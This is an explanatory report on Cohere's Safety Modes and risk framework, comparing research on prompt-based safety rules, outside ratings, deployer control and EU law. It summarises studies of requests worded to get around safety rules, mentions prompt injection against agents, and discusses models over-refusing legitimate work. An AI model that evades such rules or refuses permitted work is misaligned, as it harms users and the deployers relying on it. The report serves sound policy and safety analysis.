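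Outside researchers have tested Cohere's models, but apparently not the modes. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, used software from the evaluation company Aymara to generate 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, then dropped 24 that an AI scorer had judged inconsistently. Command R ranked last of the 20 models, averaging 52.4% safe responses, while Claude Haiku 3.5 ranked first with 86.2%. A human rater agreed with the AI scorer on 93% of a sample of 226 responses.

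Contreras's results are poor evidence about Safety Modes. He used the default settings and a version of Command R on Amazon's cloud labelled "v1:0", which is probably the original release from before the modes existed. His policies also forbid things that contextual mode permits, such as sexually explicit fiction. The scores vary widely, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

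Older public benchmarks have the same limitation. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues tested 22 models, including Command R and R+, with 5,694 risky prompts drawn from government regulations and company policies. They published it in July 2024, a month before Cohere introduced the modes. They count every refusal as a success, though they acknowledge that different uses may call for different limits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The list includes Command R and R+ but doesn't specify a safety mode for either.

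### How reliably prompts control safety behaviour

*COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the general method behind Safety Modes, which is to put rules in a prompt and rely on the model to follow them. It sets out permitted and forbidden content for organisations in eight industry scenarios, then tests seven models with 5,920 queries. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13–40% of forbidden requests worded to get around the rules.

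Command A's 85% in strict mode is much higher, but Cohere's prompts may have been far less adversarial. Cohere also trained Command A to follow the instructions for its two modes, whereas an organisation's own rules are new to the model. The COMPASS result is therefore most relevant to deployers who add their own restrictions. Those who use tools or supplied documents have to do this because strict mode isn't available to them.

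Adding rules brings another difficulty, because a request may fall under several at once. Liu, Hu and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), using 30 invented companies with 882 rules in total. They put each company's rules in the system prompt and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For example, a company might let its chatbot describe food products but forbid personal medical advice. If a user with diabetes asks about lunch options, the chatbot should describe the products without giving medical advice. The researchers specified in advance what each response had to include and avoid, and an AI judge checked for both.

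Liu and colleagues then split the requests into simpler ones that each tested a single rule. Five models made errors on 2.4–4.2% of the single-rule requests, but on 15.9–49.3% of the combined ones. Longer requests and those involving more rules weren't noticeably harder, so the difficulty seems to come from having to reconcile rules at all. Across nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rate on combined requests was 33.1%. None of the nine was Cohere's, and the exact rates are uncertain because the companies in the test were invented. But they also tried 90 such requests on three real chatbots run by city governments, and the judge marked 44 of the answers wrong.

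Contextual mode poses a similar problem even when the deployer adds nothing, because the model has to discuss sensitive subjects but withhold anything that could lead to harm. A good answer to a question about a historical poisoning might explain what happened but omit the dose. Cohere's test sorts prompts into those to answer and those to refuse, so it can't measure how often a model gets such partial answers right.

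In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe safety instructions in prompts as weak and propose control tokens instead, which are short codes that each represent one safety rule. Developers train the tokens without changing the rest of the model, and several can be switched on at once. In their experiments, the method defended well against harmful requests and substantially reduced over-refusal. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier method by Si and colleagues, who trained a single model to switch between constructive, unfiltered and refusing behaviour when it receives a special token.

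Cohere writes its instructions in plain English and also trains its models to obey them, so its approach falls between prompting alone and training a model to respond to codes. Deployers can read rules written in plain English, but they couldn't read a trained code. Codes could also give deployers somewhat less flexibility, because only someone able to train the model could add a new rule.

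## Cohere's view of AI risk and the dispute over customer-set limits

Safety Modes reflects Cohere's broader view that an AI model's danger depends mostly on where people use it. Cohere explained this view in its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, published in February 2025 as part of commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul the year before. In *Introducing Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

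### Judging risk by the place of use

Cohere rates a possible harm by its likelihood and severity in the business settings where customers use its models. Cohere's framework gives four examples.

| Possible harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory summaries of résumés | Managers deciding whom to hire | High | High |
| Insecure code | Developers handling a company's private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
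| Stories involving child sexual abuse | An AI writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Requests for code to use in cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

The two "low" ratings depend on the customer. Cohere reasons that businesses usually control what people may do with their internal systems, so few employees will ask for malware. That's plausible for an internal assistant, but the users of a bank's public help desk haven't agreed to the bank's staff rules, and people who download Command A+ and run it at home aren't subject to any employer's controls. Cohere accepts that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, but the framework doesn't include a profile for that use. Cohere has since joined other companies in a July 2026 letter supporting models with downloadable weights, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights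 in call for open-source AI*.

Most comparable policies set capability thresholds, which commit the company to extra safeguards once a model has a specified ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Cohere declined to set any. It argued that studies of such dangers were immature and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen. It objected that researchers studying biological weapons risk considered only access to information, not the other steps an attacker would need, and didn't systematically compare models with the internet.

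The last objection was a little unfair, because in January 2024 OpenAI had published an experiment comparing people who used GPT-4 and the internet with people who used the internet alone. But OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, so the experiment gave Cohere little reason to change its mind.

Cohere focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from versions already launched, and its chief scientist makes the final decision.

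This rule should stop an update from making a customer's service less safe, but it sets no minimum standard. The August 2024 Command R+ refused only about a third of forbidden requests in contextual mode, and a successor that did the same could pass. The rule also doesn't cover increases in a model's abilities. If two models each agree to write malware one time in ten, but only the newer model's malware works, the newer model is more dangerous even though its refusal rate is no worse.

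Cohere promised to update the framework but seems not to have published a later version. In early December 2026, its announcement still described the document as the first published version. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the research group METR, listed no update as of December 2025.

### Outside assessments

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gave Cohere's framework the lowest score of the twelve companies' frameworks it assessed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere scored 8%, compared with a median of 18% and a high of 34% for Anthropic. They criticised Cohere for not defining thresholds or how much risk it would tolerate, and noted that it doesn't say what would persuade it to include the catastrophic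 risks it has left out.

The score partly reflects the disagreement, because many of the criteria concern thresholds, which Cohere rejects on principle. But Cohere also scored 7% on governance, which includes board oversight and internal audit. Those would help a company manage the risk of biased résumé summaries as much as the risk of biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so Cohere may do more in practice. They judged Cohere's process for prioritising risks by likelihood and severity the clearest of the twelve.

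METR reached a similar result with a simpler method. In the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), it found that nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting a release, but Cohere's had neither.

### Evidence since the framework

The evidence on cyberattacks has become much stronger since February 2025. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that tests show frontier AI agents can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. The statement, which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has also written that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better".

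This is now an observable risk by Cohere's own standard. The framework lists malware among possible harms, but it should probably also require Cohere to measure how good its models are at attacking software.

METR's comparison cites newer evidence on biological weapons. OpenAI found that, before it added safeguards, its deep research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

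None of this evidence is specific to Command models. OpenAI was testing its own system, and Song was describing the most capable agents in general. Cohere doesn't seem to have published similar tests, so outsiders can't tell how its models compare. They may be much less capable at these tasks, but the framework includes no threshold that would trigger new safeguards if they improved.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cohere's head of safety, defended the company's emphasis on context at an October 2025 discussion hosted by Chatham House (2025), a London policy institute. She argued that risks "always have to be situated within a deployment context", since changing an airline ticket is different from flying the plane. She also said she was not among those worried about catastrophic capabilities. Simon Biggs, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that deployment matters, but described people using AI to run scams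 at a scale they couldn't have managed before.

The two examples differ in who chooses the context. An airline decides whether a model handles tickets or flies planes, so knowing the airline's choice helps predict accidents. A scammer can look for the model and service with the weakest limits, so a provider can't rely as much on the setting it intended.

### Who should write the rules

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, also dismissed talk of hypothetical dangers in a May 2026 interview with AFP, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*. She said that some people had scared the public about AI without helping it understand the real risks, which in her view include workforce disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security. She also cited the company's slogan, "ROI over AGI", which puts customers' return on investment ahead of artificial general intelligence.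 But her division between real and hypothetical risks is hard to maintain for cyberattacks, because a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities threatens infrastructure security.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed a plan for regulating the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

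Gomez published an essay, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, on 13 September. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute is over who writes them. He objected to a few dominant companies setting standards for everyone while asking for looser competition rules, and called the arrangement a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

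Gomez compares the proposal with credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose ratings would count under its rules, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. Issuers paid the firms to rate their securities. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

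Gomez isn't against public rules. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit had largely agreed that democratic countries should coordinate on standards. He has a commercial interest in his argument, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but Amodei also has a commercial interest in his own proposal.

His essay doesn't settle who should control a model's refusals. The ratings analogy raises a question about Cohere, which earns its revenue from the deployers whose behaviour it limits. Users and the wider public aren't its customers, so they have less influence over those limits.

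### The case for deployer control

A deployer usually knows its audience much better than the provider does. A hospital knows that nurses use its assistant, while Cohere may see only a question about a lethal dose, or nothing if the hospital runs the model privately. Deployers' legitimate needs also differ, as with the history service and the cautious employer.

Over-refusal under a single strict policy hurts some customers more than others. A law firm analysing assault claims sends far more requests that look dangerous than a shop answering questions about deliveries, so the firm could lose much of the model's value under a policy that the shop would barely notice.

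The deployer also has an incentive to set sensible limits, since it may lose customers if its assistant is offensive or useless. This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else.

### Users and third parties

For example, a letting agency could benefit itself and harm its tenants by telling its assistant not to discuss their right to complain. A companion app could similarly gain from the sexual content that contextual mode allows, even if some of its users are teenagers.

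Cohere replies that the core protections always apply and that its usage policy binds its customers. Both help prevent the worst abuses, but the core protections wouldn't help the tenants, because a refusal to explain their rights produces no forbidden content. The usage policy can prohibit more, but Cohere has to discover a breach before it can act. Users can't easily report a breach, since they may not know which mode or instructions the deployer has chosen.

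### Deployments that Cohere can't see

Where Cohere can see how people use its models, it monitors for attempts to obtain harmful outputs and revokes the access of abusive accounts. It can't do this when a customer runs the model on private machines.

In September 2026 Cohere extended this privacy to Model Vault, a service it hosts that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of its models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how it works. Ordinarily, a prompt is readable in the machine's memory while the model processes it, even if the customer encrypted it before sending it. The new version uses confidential computing, in which the processors encrypt and isolate that memory so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the prompt. Only the customer has the keys to decrypt the answer. The service also returns an attestation report, which customers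 can use to check the hardware, software and security policies protecting their data.

Businesses have good reasons to want prompts that the model's provider can't read. Kerner mentions reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy. But when Cohere deliberately gives up the ability to read a customer's prompts, it can't investigate suspicious ones.

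Cohere's answer is that private customers must do the monitoring. This is reasonable when the customer is a bank that wants to catch misuse by its staff, but it doesn't help when the customer is the source of the abuse. An automated filter inside the encrypted environment could block some requests without revealing them to Cohere, but it couldn't alert Cohere to a customer who kept trying.

### Two modes and many possible rules

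Two modes can't match every customer's needs. Cohere replies that deployers can add custom instructions, but these rank below Cohere's own safety instruction, and models often struggle to apply several rules at once.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. The deployer writes its safety rules in free text, and the provider trains the model to follow whatever rules it receives. For example, a game studio could allow fictional violence but forbid hate speech, without waiting for Cohere to offer a mode with that combination.

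To train such a model, the researchers pair requests with many sets of rules and generate several answers to each. An AI judge identifies the risks in each answer and checks whether it addresses the request. The method penalises forbidden risks more heavily than failure to help, and trains the model to prefer answers with lower penalties. Whether the model learns to prefer an answer containing a violent scene therefore depends on the rules paired with the request.

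Their score combines helpfulness and obedience:

score = average of (helpfulness × safety)

The score multiplies helpfulness, which runs from 0 to 1, by safety, which is 1 if the answer follows the deployer's rules and −1 if it breaks them. A fully helpful answer therefore scores 1 if the rules allow it and −1 if they don't, while an unhelpful refusal scores 0. A model that refuses everything gets 0 overall, whereas it would get 50% on Cohere's safety mode accuracy, which looks better.

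The method controlled models substantially better than putting rules and examples in the prompt of a model without this training. It would address the complaint that the modes are too coarse, but it would worsen the conflict with users and third parties, because deployers could write permissions as well as restrictions. A provider would still need its own list of things that no deployer can allow.

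### Agents

Safety Modes restricts the topics a model will write about, but an agent can do damage without mentioning any of them. For example, an assistant can email a customer's records to the wrong person without writing anything violent, sexual or profane. Making strict mode available to agents wouldn't prevent such mistakes.

Cohere's framework addresses the problem with security measures. The deployment risks it lists include "excessive agency" and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Its safeguards include isolated customer environments and barriers against unintended network connections. A deployer can also restrict which systems an agent may use.

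These controls suit agents better than topic rules do. If an agent can't reach the payroll system, an attacker can't persuade it to misuse that system. But an agent that handles refunds needs permission to issue them, and access controls alone won't stop it from issuing one to a fraudster. The deployer also needs limits on amounts, or a person who approves unusual cases.

### How other companies divide control

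OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also let deployers adjust some limits and reserve others for themselves.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. The 2025 versions label each section with a level of authority, so developers can see which rules they may change. Cohere ranks instructions in a similar order but gives no full list of the core harms that customers can't unlock.

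Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict its default behaviour, or expand it within Anthropic's limits, but they can't turn Claude against its users' basic interests. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services when life is at risk. Under this rule, the letting agency's assistant could decline to discuss complaints but would have to say so. Cohere's published safety instructions contain no equivalent protection for users.

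Google gives developers using its Gemini models separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each has several settings, including off, but protections against core harms such as child abuse material stay on. This allows more combinations than Cohere's two modes. However, the filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is, so a developer who blocks only high-probability material may let through more harmful content that was rated less likely to be unsafe.

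### What EU law assigns to each company

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" a little differently than the AI industry does. If a bank builds a help desk on a Command model and runs it under its own name, the bank is usually the provider of that AI system, and Cohere is the provider of the general-purpose model underneath. The bank is also the deployer if it uses the system in its work.

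Model providers generally have to tell the companies building on their models what the models can and can't do. For example, those companies need to know that strict mode is unavailable with tools or documents. The Act waives this duty for some open-source models, which might include Command A+.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, but they usually don't cover an ordinary help desk, and they start later than the Act's rules for models. Under the high-risk rules, the system's provider has to manage its risks, while the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system in use. This partly supports Cohere's position that the company that can see what is happening should do the monitoring, but choosing strict mode doesn't satisfy any of these duties.

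The EU AI Act gives providers more responsibility for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must assess and reduce those risks itself, whatever its customers do. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a risk framework that meets set criteria. Cohere signed the code in 2025. For models with systemic risk, the code requires measurable risk tiers defined by capability, and Cohere's framework has none.

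It's unclear whether any Command model reaches that level. A common estimate of the number of calculations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. By that estimate, Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, would reach that level if it were trained on about 15 trillion tokens.
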